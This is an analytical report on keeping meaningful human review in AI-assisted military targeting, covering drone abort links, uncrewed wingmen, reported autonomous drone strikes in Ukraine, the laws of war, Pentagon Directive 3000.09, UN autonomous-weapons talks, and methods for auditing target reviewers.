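A time limit restricts how old the operator's last look can be. If vehicles pass at random, on average once every T seconds, the chance that at least one arrives within t seconds of that look is 1 − e^(−t/T). On a quiet road with one vehicle every five minutes, the chance is about 4 per cent for a 12-second gap and 86 per cent for a ten-minute one. On a street with a vehicle every 30 seconds, the chance for a 12-second gap is 33 per cent. So a limit strict enough for a country road may be far too loose for a town. A time limit will also cancel many good attacks, because the timer runs whether or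 not anything has changed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation propose a different time rule, which would legally require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before a machine uses lethal force on its own. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds is better than a reflex, but even a full minute would not have helped the operator in the bus example, because the road was empty until after lock-on.

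A geographic limit can stop a drone from following a truck into a village or flying back over its own side's positions. To enforce the limit, the drone must know where it is, which is harder when the enemy is jamming satellite navigation. The limit is also only as good as the information in the map. In June 1972, the gunship crew who fired on a civilian convoy near Tay Ninh were following a rule based on a map line.

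The abort link is the only one of the four that brings a person back into the attack. Designers have to decide what the drone should do when it receives no signal. In Vietnam, a pilot who heard nothing did not attack, and usually had to fly round and try again. If a drone also aborts when it receives no signal, the enemy can defeat every attack by jamming the link, which armies bought lock-on guidance to prevent. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues that lost communications provide the strongest military case for autonomy but also remove the human fail-safe.

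A fibre-optic cable avoids this choice, because jammers cannot interfere with it and the operator can keep watching until impact. According to StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026), 32 per cent of Ukrainian drones and 24 per cent of Russian drones have such cables. A cable limits a drone's range, though, so it would not suit a strike on a convoy 240 kilometres away.

A working link also has to be fast enough. If the video took one second to arrive and the order took another, the drone in the example would fly 55 metres in the meantime. In the Lieber Institute article *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan therefore calls for guarantees about how quickly an override takes effect under jamming. He also suggests tests in which the system is made to misidentify something, to see whether the operator catches it.

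Having the software abort a strike when its confidence falls helps most against tracking failures. It might have kept the Lancet from hitting the debris, if the match weakened as the drone turned away. But harmless causes such as dust can also lower the match, so a strict threshold wastes drones. A high match can also be wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that when conditions differ from the training data, neither the system nor its operator can reliably flag errors as they happen. A confidence threshold can't fix that, because the confidence score is itself wrong in those cases.

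None of the four uses the fact that the bus was in plain view of the camera. Engineers could train a separate detector to look for buses and people near the target and turn the drone away when it finds them. The detector would use evidence that the tracker ignores, although it could not distinguish a bus full of schoolchildren from one full of soldiers. The drone would also need somewhere safe to go, since it would still be carrying five kilograms of explosive.

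### Uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is building a larger and more expensive version of the same arrangement. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies with a crewed fighter. It can search ahead, draw enemy fire or carry extra missiles. Software flies the CCA, so the fighter's pilot can give it tasks without steering it.

Visser imagines an Australian attack on enemy air defences to show how authority might be divided. Uncrewed Ghost Bats detect a new threat and recommend a change of formation. The commander, in an F-35, authorizes them to make small manoeuvres on their own but keeps authority over lethal force. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the American programme likewise aims to make sensing and coordination more autonomous while leaving the final decision to use force with a person.

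The pilot of the crewed fighter then resembles a controller who clears a strike aircraft, except that the wingman has no pilot. The fighter pilot's information may also come largely from the wingman's sensors. "The pilot authorizes the weapon" accurately describes two different arrangements. If the wingman detects and classifies a target, then fires when the pilot agrees, the machine is effectively both designator and shooter, and the pilot is an approver like the officer using Maven. If the pilot detects the target with the fighter's own radar and the wingman only carries the missile, the pilot is the designator.

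The programme moved from prototypes to production in June 2026, when the Air Force awarded contracts to Anduril and General Atomics (Aviation Week, *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics*). It also chose six companies for the software that runs the missions (Ryan 2026, *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*). By September it wanted at least 500 of the aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). On 2 December, Singsit (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that General Atomics' aircraft had launched an air-to-air missile in a test.

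A launch like that is evidence that the aircraft can carry out an order to fire, but it gives little evidence of how well a pilot can judge whether to give one.

Khachatryan makes the best case that wingmen could improve that judgement. These uncrewed aircraft can fly ahead, trigger enemy radars and draw missiles that would otherwise force the pilot to dodge. That gives the pilot time to compare sensors, look for civilians, change direction or call off the attack. Khachatryan adds that the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so a pilot with more time and better information has fewer excuses for a mistake.

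The first half of this argument fits what happened in Vietnam, where pilots under fire or short of fuel made some of their worst decisions. A wingman's camera might also add evidence, such as a view of the far side of a building when the pilot can see only the front. That would be a real second look if the pilot sees the picture and not just a label saying "hostile".

But supervising the wingmen also takes time. In an invented example, a pilot has 60 seconds before a strike and spends 40 on threats, which leaves 20 for the target. Wingmen cut the time spent on threats to 10 seconds, but each one needs 10 seconds of the pilot's attention. With two wingmen the pilot has 30 seconds for the target, with three 20, the same as with no wingmen, and with four only 10. Lieutenant General Cropsey's warning that operators are already overloaded suggests the problem is real.

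Commanders could also use the time for more attacks, as they seem to have done in Iran. Khachatryan does not claim that wingmen will automatically make strikes more careful. He wants realistic trials with jamming, decoys and civilians nearby, in which pilots must verify targets and abort missions while supervising their wingmen. He also wants new tests after each major software update, because an update can change how the aircraft behaves. By contrast, a controller in Vietnam who had worked with a squadron for a month had some idea of what its pilots would do.

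### When software picks the target too

A drone that can recognize trucks and steer into one needs little extra equipment to choose which truck to hit without a person confirming the target.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said in June 2026 that two years earlier, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones had cut their communication links, searched for targets with their own software and killed Russian soldiers. He called this "Terminator mode." AvBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him on the rule the drones followed in a certain area: "Everything it sees will be killed." He said his company had not repeated the trial.

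Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said Ukrainian forces are testing such systems in Russian-occupied Crimea. Both statements can be true if testing does not count as fielding. The drones near Chasiv Yar sent back no video, so there may be no record of what each one attacked, just as nobody saw the results of most Flasher strikes in Laos.

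People still decide where such a weapon may search, what class of object it may attack and how long it may keep looking. A rough formula shows how these decisions combine. Let A be the area in square kilometres, d the number of civilian vehicles in each square kilometre at the start, r the number that arrive in each square kilometre every hour, and T the duration in hours. Let m be the chance that the software takes a civilian vehicle for a target. If the drones examine every vehicle, then:

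**expected number of civilian vehicles attacked = A(d + rT)m**

Suppose ten drones search two square kilometres for half an hour, with d at 3 and r at 6. They will come across 12 civilian vehicles. If the permitted class is tanks and the software mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, the expected number of mistakes is 0.24, or about one every four missions. Halving the area halves that number. Cutting the search to six minutes instead reduces it only to about 0.14, because the drones still come across the vehicles that were there at the start. If the commander changes the class from "tank" to "any vehicle", m rises to nearly 1, and there are more civilian vehicles in the area than the ten drones can attack.

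The choice of target class therefore matters at least as much as the choice of area, and it depends on an error rate the commander may not know. A rate of 2 per cent on a test range could be much higher in a village full of tractors. The commander's other information can also be out of date, like the assumption that no civilians remained in Vietnam's free-fire areas. A controller overhead at least had a chance of recognizing families who had stayed, whereas ten drones ordered to attack any vehicle would hit their cars.

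Limiting what the software can choose does not make an attack safe if the place is full of civilians. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian investigators believe an operator had programmed it to fly to the station, where it was supposed to pick its own final target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone's makers had trained it to recognize propane tanks. It failed to get round a building on the way and exploded there. Bondar called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

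The evidence for autonomy is good but indirect. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and none of the about six drones in the group was transmitting. Investigators also found code listing the kinds of object the software could attack. Meduza notes that The New York Times's report shows wreckage of other drones from the attacks, but not of the one that killed the three people.

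In this case, the area was one petrol station, the class was a particular kind of tank, and the search would have lasted seconds. The drone hit a building before it reached the tanks, so the software may never have identified the wrong object. A person with live video might have steered round the building or seen people outside. But somebody had already chosen to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and there is no particular reason to think that the same person would have called off the strike while watching the video.

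## What do the law and military policy require of each role?

The laws of war require people to verify a target before they attack it, and to stop if it turns out to be the wrong one. They do not require a second person or a second source of evidence, and neither do American, British or NATO policies on AI in weapons. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to continue discussions.

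### Verifying a target and cancelling an attack

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Under the rule of proportionality, they must also refrain from an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a pilot with two minutes over a target is required to check less than a planner with a week.

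The United States and Türkiye have not joined the treaty, but the duty to verify is also customary law (Sari, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, University of Exeter, 2026). Customary law generally binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

Article 57 also requires the attacking side to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The treaty doesn't specify who must do this. In its 1987 commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies the duty mainly to the people carrying out the attack, who may see things the planners could not.

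So the duty to verify a target depends on the decision a person makes, whatever their job title. It falls most clearly on the designator and on any commander who approves the target. The shooter must stop the attack if a mistake about the target becomes apparent. A pilot who is free to choose whether to attack arguably also "decides upon" the attack and so must verify the target.

A pilot who sees only smoke and trees can bomb the wrong village without breaking this rule, because no mistake has become apparent to him. The law requires him to use the evidence he has, but it's much less clear that it requires anyone to give him evidence.

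### Relying on someone else's target

Lawyers judge an attacker's decision by the information reasonably available at the time, so an attacker can rely a good deal on other people. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, thinking the building was a Yugoslav arms-procurement office. Officers checked the location against databases of protected buildings, which still listed the embassy at its old address.

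A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined the case in 2000. It concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had misinformed them.

This is fair to the crew, who had no way of knowing. But if everyone relies on the same wrong record, each of them may have a good defence, so whether individuals are held liable is weak evidence of whether the procedure gave anyone a chance to find the mistake. A state can still owe compensation when no individual has committed a crime, and the United States did pay China.

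### Hanan v. Germany

In 2009, a German colonel ordered a strike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, and an American crew carried it out. The strike led to the best-known court judgment on a decision divided in this way. Abdul Hanan, an Afghan who lost two young sons, complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had not investigated their deaths properly.

On 16 February 2021, the court held that Germany had a duty to investigate the strike even though it took place in Afghanistan, partly because Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its own soldiers there. It found unanimously that the investigation had been good enough. It did not decide whether the strike itself was lawful.

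The German federal prosecutor investigated Colonel Klein and his air controller and closed the case in April 2010. The relevant war crime applies only if the attacker expects with certainty that the attack will cause excessive harm to civilians. The prosecutor accepted that Klein had believed everyone at the tankers was an insurgent, partly because his staff had checked with their informant at least seven times that no civilians were there.

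Seven calls are good evidence that Klein was sincere, which the prosecutor had to establish, but weak evidence about the crowd. Questioning an informant repeatedly might reveal that he is changing his story, but not that he is mistaken if his story stays the same.

The prosecutor's case covered the German side of the decision, while the American crew answered to their own authorities. A NATO inquiry examined the whole event, but criminal responsibility depended on what each person had believed, and the crew had come to share the designator's mistaken belief. If prosecutors had found that the crew also acted in good faith, the strike would have had no effective check even though both parties were honest.

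### When the shooter is software

In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN talks, noted that the laws of war place obligations on states and individuals, not machines, as ThePrint reported. If software takes over the shooter's work, the shooter's legal duties either pass to a person or lapse in practice.

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the thing it describes is a lawful target, and establishing which particular person or object to attack. An operator who locks a drone onto one truck can do all four before the drone flies off on its own. But if the operator sends a weapon to find any tank within a certain area, they cannot do the last, because nobody yet knows which tank the weapon will attack.

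Sari concludes that the duty applies to the actual object attacked, so nobody can fully meet it when they switch on a weapon that picks its own target from a class. The ICRC, as Sari reads it, suggests that the operator must fully meet the duty before launch. If both are right, it is hard to see how anyone could lawfully use such a weapon. Sari avoids this result by dividing the four tasks between the operator and the machine, but this is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's view that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

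Proportionality raises the same problem. A tank in an empty field and a tank outside a full school may both be lawful targets, but the harm to civilians would be very different. The operator can't weigh that harm before knowing which tank the weapon will strike.

The duty to cancel is even harder to apply. The drone that locked onto a parked truck then lost its link, so nobody saw the bus in its video. On a narrow reading, nobody had a duty to stop, because nothing had "become apparent" to anyone. But Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapon, so a wider reading would require a commander who expects jamming to allow for it before launch. The wider reading is more convincing, because under the narrow one an army could escape the duty by making sure nobody was looking.

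### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon sets American policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and adjusted in 2017 and January 2023. Sari still cited the 2023 version in August 2026. The directive's central requirement is that developers design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

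The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if the operator selects a specific group of targets instead of a single one. An autonomous weapon usually needs approval from several of the Pentagon's most senior officials, but there are exceptions, including supervised guns that defend ships and bases against very fast attacks. Deveraux adds that developers must show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts and that the people concerned can audit and explain the technology.

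Two of the directive's provisions affect a machine in the shooter's role. An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or request instructions. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft loses its communications link, it must not attack a target that no authorized operator selected.

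These limits are useful because they would prohibit a drone that had lost its link from switching to a second truck. But the drone could still continue towards the first truck, whether or not a bus was nearby, because the rule preserves the operator's choice of target without requiring anyone to look at it again.

The directive's main requirement, appropriate human judgement over the use of force, can be met without a second person checking the target. If one officer watches a video feed, selects a truck and launches a drone alone, that officer has exercised judgement, though whether it was "appropriate" depends on the circumstances. If a commander also looks at the same feed for 20 seconds and agrees, two people have exercised judgement, but the commander has no evidence that the officer lacked. The directive permits either procedure. It also concerns what the design allows people to do,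 which is different from what they do under pressure.

The wording is vague so that it can cover different uses. The United States told the UN expert group in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgement could differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. A ship's gun has only a few seconds to stop a missile, so a rule requiring a second opinion before it fires would get sailors killed. But a standard loose enough for that gun gives very little guidance to an officer approving a strike on a house.

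The directive also covers weapons, and Maven is not a weapon. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) identifies a regulatory gap where AI is used to develop targets. So an American drone that selects a truck by itself has to pass a senior review for autonomous weapons, while software that lists the same truck for an officer to approve does not.

DiNapoli is equally critical of the common promise to keep a "human in the loop", because the phrase sets no minimum for the quality of that person's involvement. It's also unclear where the loop begins. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering, but the same driver is only supervising if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting, and argues that American practice already applies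 it in a disjointed way.

### The allies' wording

An article on The Cove compares the standards Australian officers may encounter when they work with allies. It covers targets that AI recommends, where the person deciding has the second role.

| Who | Document | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| United Kingdom | Joint Service Publication 936 (2024) | "appropriate human oversight" |
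| United Kingdom | *Ambitious, safe, responsible* | "meaningful human control", through involvement suited to the context |
| NATO | Principles of responsible use (2021, revised 2024) | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Australia | Defence AI policy (March 2026) | Lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls |

The British word "oversight" comes closest to describing a second role, since a person usually oversees the work of someone else or a machine, while one officer can exercise "judgment" alone. But a person who has only the machine's own summary is still overseeing it, so the British wording doesn't require separate evidence either. NATO's phrase about responsibility establishes who is accountable for a strike, much as a ground commander's initials did in Vietnam.

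Australia has not published an operational standard for these decisions. The Cove article describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds, at 2.47 am, to approve a target that an ally's software recommends with a confidence of 0.94. Allied intelligence staff spent 16 hours preparing the case, and the commander has never met any of them. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. In practice, according to the article, Australians in this position work to whatever standard the ally has built into the tool.

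The article suggests questions for the legal officer, the first of which is whether the target is lawful based on the verification the officers have "independent of the AI". None of the official wordings in the table requires this much, but the list is one writer's non-binding proposal.

The article also describes a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025, which Australia did not join, as advocating meaningful human control. The passages quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) are more procedural. In them, Brazil, speaking for the 42, said that the UN expert group's draft at the time was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

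The draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". During the week of the joint statement, delegates were still debating what that phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). Support for the word "meaningful" had weakened by then. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an event around the expert group's last session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

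### Who determined the target?

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 the states asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, and the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

Paragraph 25 of the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. The text, quoted in Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers weapons and other components operating together that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system.

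Much of the argument was about how far a person had to determine the target for a weapon to fall outside this description. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript, covers the debate of 1 September. Israel held that the essential question was who determined the target. In its view, once a person had done so, the critical judgement had been made and the moment of the attack should not matter.

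Norway wanted to require more. It accepted that a weapon should fall outside if the operator had picked a vehicle with a particular licence plate, or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". Three named enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not count as a specific group. Norway also wanted the operator to have settled the circumstances of the attack. Singapore objected that this is impossible, because the weather changes and enemies act unexpectedly, and proposed that operators take the anticipated circumstances into account.

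China raised an older problem with defining autonomous weapons. Since the First World War, armies have used weapons that the victim sets off, so the person who lays one can't know when that will happen. A definition that covered every weapon whose operator did not fix the moment of attack would include many simple devices.

In the case of the truck and the bus, Israel's test is met at lock-on, because a person chose the truck. Norway's test would also depend on whether the operator had decided what should happen if the road stopped being empty. The tests differ on whether choosing a target is enough, or whether somebody must also take responsibility for conditions at the site when the weapon arrives.

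According to a later United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding of the exclusion before the group adopted the report. Under that understanding, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they have chosen only a category and the system decides which members to attack, the system falls within the description.

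The report's description would cover the ten drones near Chasiv Yar, but apparently not a drone locked onto one truck. It presumably also excludes software that nominates targets for a person to approve, because a person intervenes. It therefore leaves out the two arrangements that still have a human in one of the roles, where a second look would be easiest to keep.

Sari says the words "operating together" could also cover a loose network of sensors, computers and weapons in which the part that identifies the target changes from one attack to the next. Under that reading, an army could not avoid the description by giving the designator's job to one machine and the shooter's to another. But Sari thinks the wording does not make clear which ordinary sensors would become parts of a weapon and so might need a legal review.

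A draft of the report included a paragraph on human judgement and control for the weapons covered. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep it and drew attention to a "responsible chain of command", which would ensure that a human could assess whether an attack was lawful. Such a chain would prevent an army from deploying a weapon for which nobody is accountable, but would not ensure that the people in it had good information.

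Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it interpreted the references to judgement and control as neither creating a new legal standard nor requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the final report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

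### The November conference

A review conference in Geneva in November was to decide whether to start negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it do so. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted wide support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But any one country could block a decision, and on the opening day The Straits Times reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) that the two countries looked set to resist.

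Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. Supporters of a treaty first gave up a binding "protocol" for an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention had been removed.

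Løvold favours a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the same outcome. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though she accepted that people might view it less favourably.

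### Where each side would put the human designator

Supporters of a binding treaty want some choices to stay with people regardless of what a commander considers appropriate. In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. The proposal would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

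Under the ICRC's proposed rules, a person would have to select each human target. A person could also choose tanks as a class of target and let the weapon find one. An autonomous weapon could not select a petrol station or a civilian lorry, because these become military objectives only through how somebody is using them. The attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would have broken this rule even if the drone had recognized the propane tanks perfectly. But the proposals would not affect a list like Lavender's if an officer approved each name, however quickly.

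According to ThePrint, the United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough. There is a respectable case for this, since Article 57 already applies to every attack and an army can change its own policy much faster than 128 states can amend a treaty. National policy can also set different rules for a ship under missile attack and a patrol in a town. Each military would then decide the human designator's role. Under the American directive, that person may select one truck or may activate a weapon that selects its own targets. The disadvantage is that outsiders can seldom tell what a military has decided, and allies in the same operation may have decided differently.

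Deveraux counts the choice of when and where to use a weapon as human control, and thinks policy has paid too much attention to the last moments of a strike. In this view, the designator is the commander who sets the mission, the permitted targets and the limits. Deveraux proposes that trained and certified staff plan each use with a checklist, that commanders answer for unintended attacks, and that the military record mishaps in a database, much as it already does for aviation accidents. This is more than the directive now requires of the people who use these weapons, and the database could reveal errors that nobody sees at present.

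One of Deveraux's precedents is the landmine, which armies have long used without a person watching each one. The comparison is accurate, but it also shows a weakness in this kind of control, because a commander who carefully chooses where and when to lay a minefield still cannot know who will walk into it years later. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty for that reason. An autonomous weapon that searches for half an hour is far less dangerous in this respect than a mine that lasts for decades, so whether Deveraux's argument holds depends heavily on the length of the mission.

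## How could a strike system keep a second look, and at what cost?

To keep a second look, a strike system must give reviewers separate evidence, enough time to use it, the power to stop the attack and no reason to fear using that power. It must also record who knew what, so others can tell whether the check worked. An overseer, such as an inspector general or a committee of legislators, could test for all of these. The second look mainly takes staff time, which an army can spare when striking buildings but not always when supporting troops under fire.

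Definitions of meaningful human control usually don't require separate evidence. *Meaningful Human Command* lists four elements they tend to share: operators have training and clear information from the system, they can intervene in time, developers have tested the system thoroughly, and somebody is accountable for it throughout its life. The strike on the school at Minab could have met all four, and the officers who approved it could still have seen only the outdated record.

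### Testing for separate evidence

An auditor can take a sample of approved targets and trace each source the approver used back to whoever collected the information. This tracing is necessary because staff can inflate a simple count of sources by citing three reports that copy the same database entry. The useful figure is the share of approvals that relied on at least one source the designator had not used.

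Planted mistakes are a more direct test. During an exercise, auditors add false targets to the list, such as a clinic that an old record calls a barracks, and count how many the reviewers reject. Suppose they plant 40 and the reviewers reject 16. The auditors then examine the 24 that got through and find that 20 of them could not have been detected with the evidence the reviewers had. In the formula for shared errors, b is 20 out of 40, or 0.5. The reviewers missed four of the 20 mistakes they could have seen, so q is 0.2. If these reviewers were more careful, they would catch at most four more mistakes, but a new source of evidence could expose some of the other 20.

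Exercise staff can make this test too easy, and reviewers who expect a test may look harder than usual. An outside team should choose the false targets, base them on real accidents and change them each time. Planting them during live operations would better show how reviewers ordinarily behave, but people could die if a reviewer missed one.

Rejection rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If reviewers reject 1 per cent of nominations, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive. The rate becomes informative when auditors also thoroughly check a random sample of nominations. If they find that 4 per cent of nominations are wrong, the reviewers are missing at least three-quarters of the mistakes, even if every rejection was correct. Commanders should not set a quota for rejections, because reviewers can meet it by rejecting unimportant targets.

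### Forty-two shifts for a thousand targets

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He added that AI could turn processes that took hours or days into seconds, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. A 20-second review could fit both statements. The table shows how many eight-hour shifts it would take to review 1,000 targets nominated in one day, if reviewers worked without a break.

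| Review time per target | Total review time | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 42 |

If reviewers spent only six hours of each shift on targets, the 20-minute review would need 56 shifts. That is still modest compared with the labour that AI saves. CSET reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Adding 42 reviewers would triple the team to 62, about 3 per cent of the 2,000. The comparison is rough, since the corps was not necessarily handling 1,000 targets a day.

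The busiest days are also rare. Airwars notes that Israel announced 1,600 Hezbollah targets hit in the first 24 hours of its September 2024 campaign in Lebanon, but only 280 on a day later that week. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each target would take 67 shifts for the first 24 hours and 12 for the later day.

Many first-day targets are buildings that planners have listed for months or years, so reviewers can start checking them before the war. Ten people could spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 buildings in just over four working days. The school at Minab had been separate from the naval base for about a decade, so there was plenty of time for such a review.

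Reviews of targets found during the fighting are harder to staff because the targets arrive in bursts. Forty-two shifts spread over a day put 14 reviewers on duty at once, and together they clear 42 targets an hour. If 200 targets arrive at once, the last one waits nearly five hours. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes a system optimized for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would require 333 reviewers working at once. No army is likely to provide that many, so at that pace most targets would get a very short review or none.

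An overseer can check the system's logs to see how long each decision took, but a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. A long review can also reach the wrong conclusion. On 29 August 2021, American officials tracked a Toyota Corolla in Kabul for eight hours before a drone strike killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, who was driving it, and nine members of his family. According to CBS News, the US Air Force's inspector general found that confirmation bias had led officials to see Ahmadi's activity as hostile. He recommended a "red team" to argue against the prevailing view.

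Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports another of his findings in its title. Eight hours of watching could not replace a careful look in the last two minutes. An overseer should therefore also measure the time between the reviewer's last look and the weapon's release.

### Which targets get the long review?

In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, written at the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose letting software set the number of human checks for each target. Their program calculates a score from 0 to 1 using the AI's confidence in its detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets with a dial.

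Above 0.75, a person verifies the AI's output at every stage. Below 0.25, the AI handles everything except the final authorization, which a person always gives. In between, a person steps in if the AI's confidence or its assessment of the risk to civilians and friendly troops fails a strict threshold. The paper presents a design and leaves experiments for later work.

The proposal makes sensible use of scarce staff, since analysts could not re-inspect thousands of detections without a long backlog. But an image classifier can identify a large building inside a naval base with 98 per cent confidence without any evidence of whether the building is now a school. The officer who gives final authorization might not catch the mistake either, because that officer reviews the information and recommendations that the AI supplies.

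A commander could instead assign reviews according to who might be harmed and how old the information is. The table divides 1,000 targets from a hypothetical day this way.

| Targets | Number | Review on the day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sites that staff reviewed for 20 minutes before the war | 600 | 1 minute, to look for changes | 10 hours |
| Military vehicles in open country | 300 | 2 minutes | 10 hours |
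| Individual people, and new targets in towns | 100 | 20 minutes | 33 hours |

This takes seven shifts on the day and 25 beforehand. Staff in a hurry could cheat by calling a village "open country". To discourage that, the system could send a random 5 per cent of the first two groups to a 20-minute review, which would take two more shifts. The same sample would help commanders estimate the error rate. One day's sample of 45 would give only a rough estimate. If it contained two mistakes, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A month of samples would narrow that range considerably.

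Twenty minutes is too long to wait for troops under fire. In Vietnam, half of all clashes ended within that time. Lowrance and colleagues would let a commander accept more risk when the enemy might overrun friendly forces. This is reasonable partly because the troops can often see who is shooting at them. What they see provides the separate evidence, so the reviewer mainly has to confirm that the mark is in the right place.

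Staff may use the emergency procedure when there is no emergency. The Germans at Kunduz declared troops in contact when nobody was fighting, and the inspector general described the Kabul strike as self-defence against a threat that officials wrongly believed was imminent. An overseer should count how often staff declare an emergency and check afterwards how often they were right.

Some of the steps that AI speeds up don't need a second look. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force special operations, credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A warning about a missile battery can save a crew, and a false warning usually leads only to a detour.

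A review may also give an opponent time to move or strike first. Lowrance and colleagues expect a war between advanced armies to produce thousands of targets a day, with each side trying to destroy the other's weapons first. A missile launcher that moves every ten minutes will be gone before a 20-minute review ends. This is a strong reason to keep reviews short for launchers in open country, but it does little to justify hurrying a strike on a building.

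Striking more targets does not necessarily win a war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported in late November that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region after more than 13,000 strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A slower campaign might have done no better, but the result makes it harder to argue that delaying strikes on fixed targets by a few hours would have kept the United States from winning.

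### The power to stop, and the price of using it

Auditors can test whether a reviewer can stop an attack by ordering a halt at random moments in an exercise and recording how often the attack ends in time. They should include moments after launch and periods of jamming, because a test with a perfect radio link would overstate how often a halt works. They should also count how often commanders overrule a reviewer, and require a named commander to give a reason each time.

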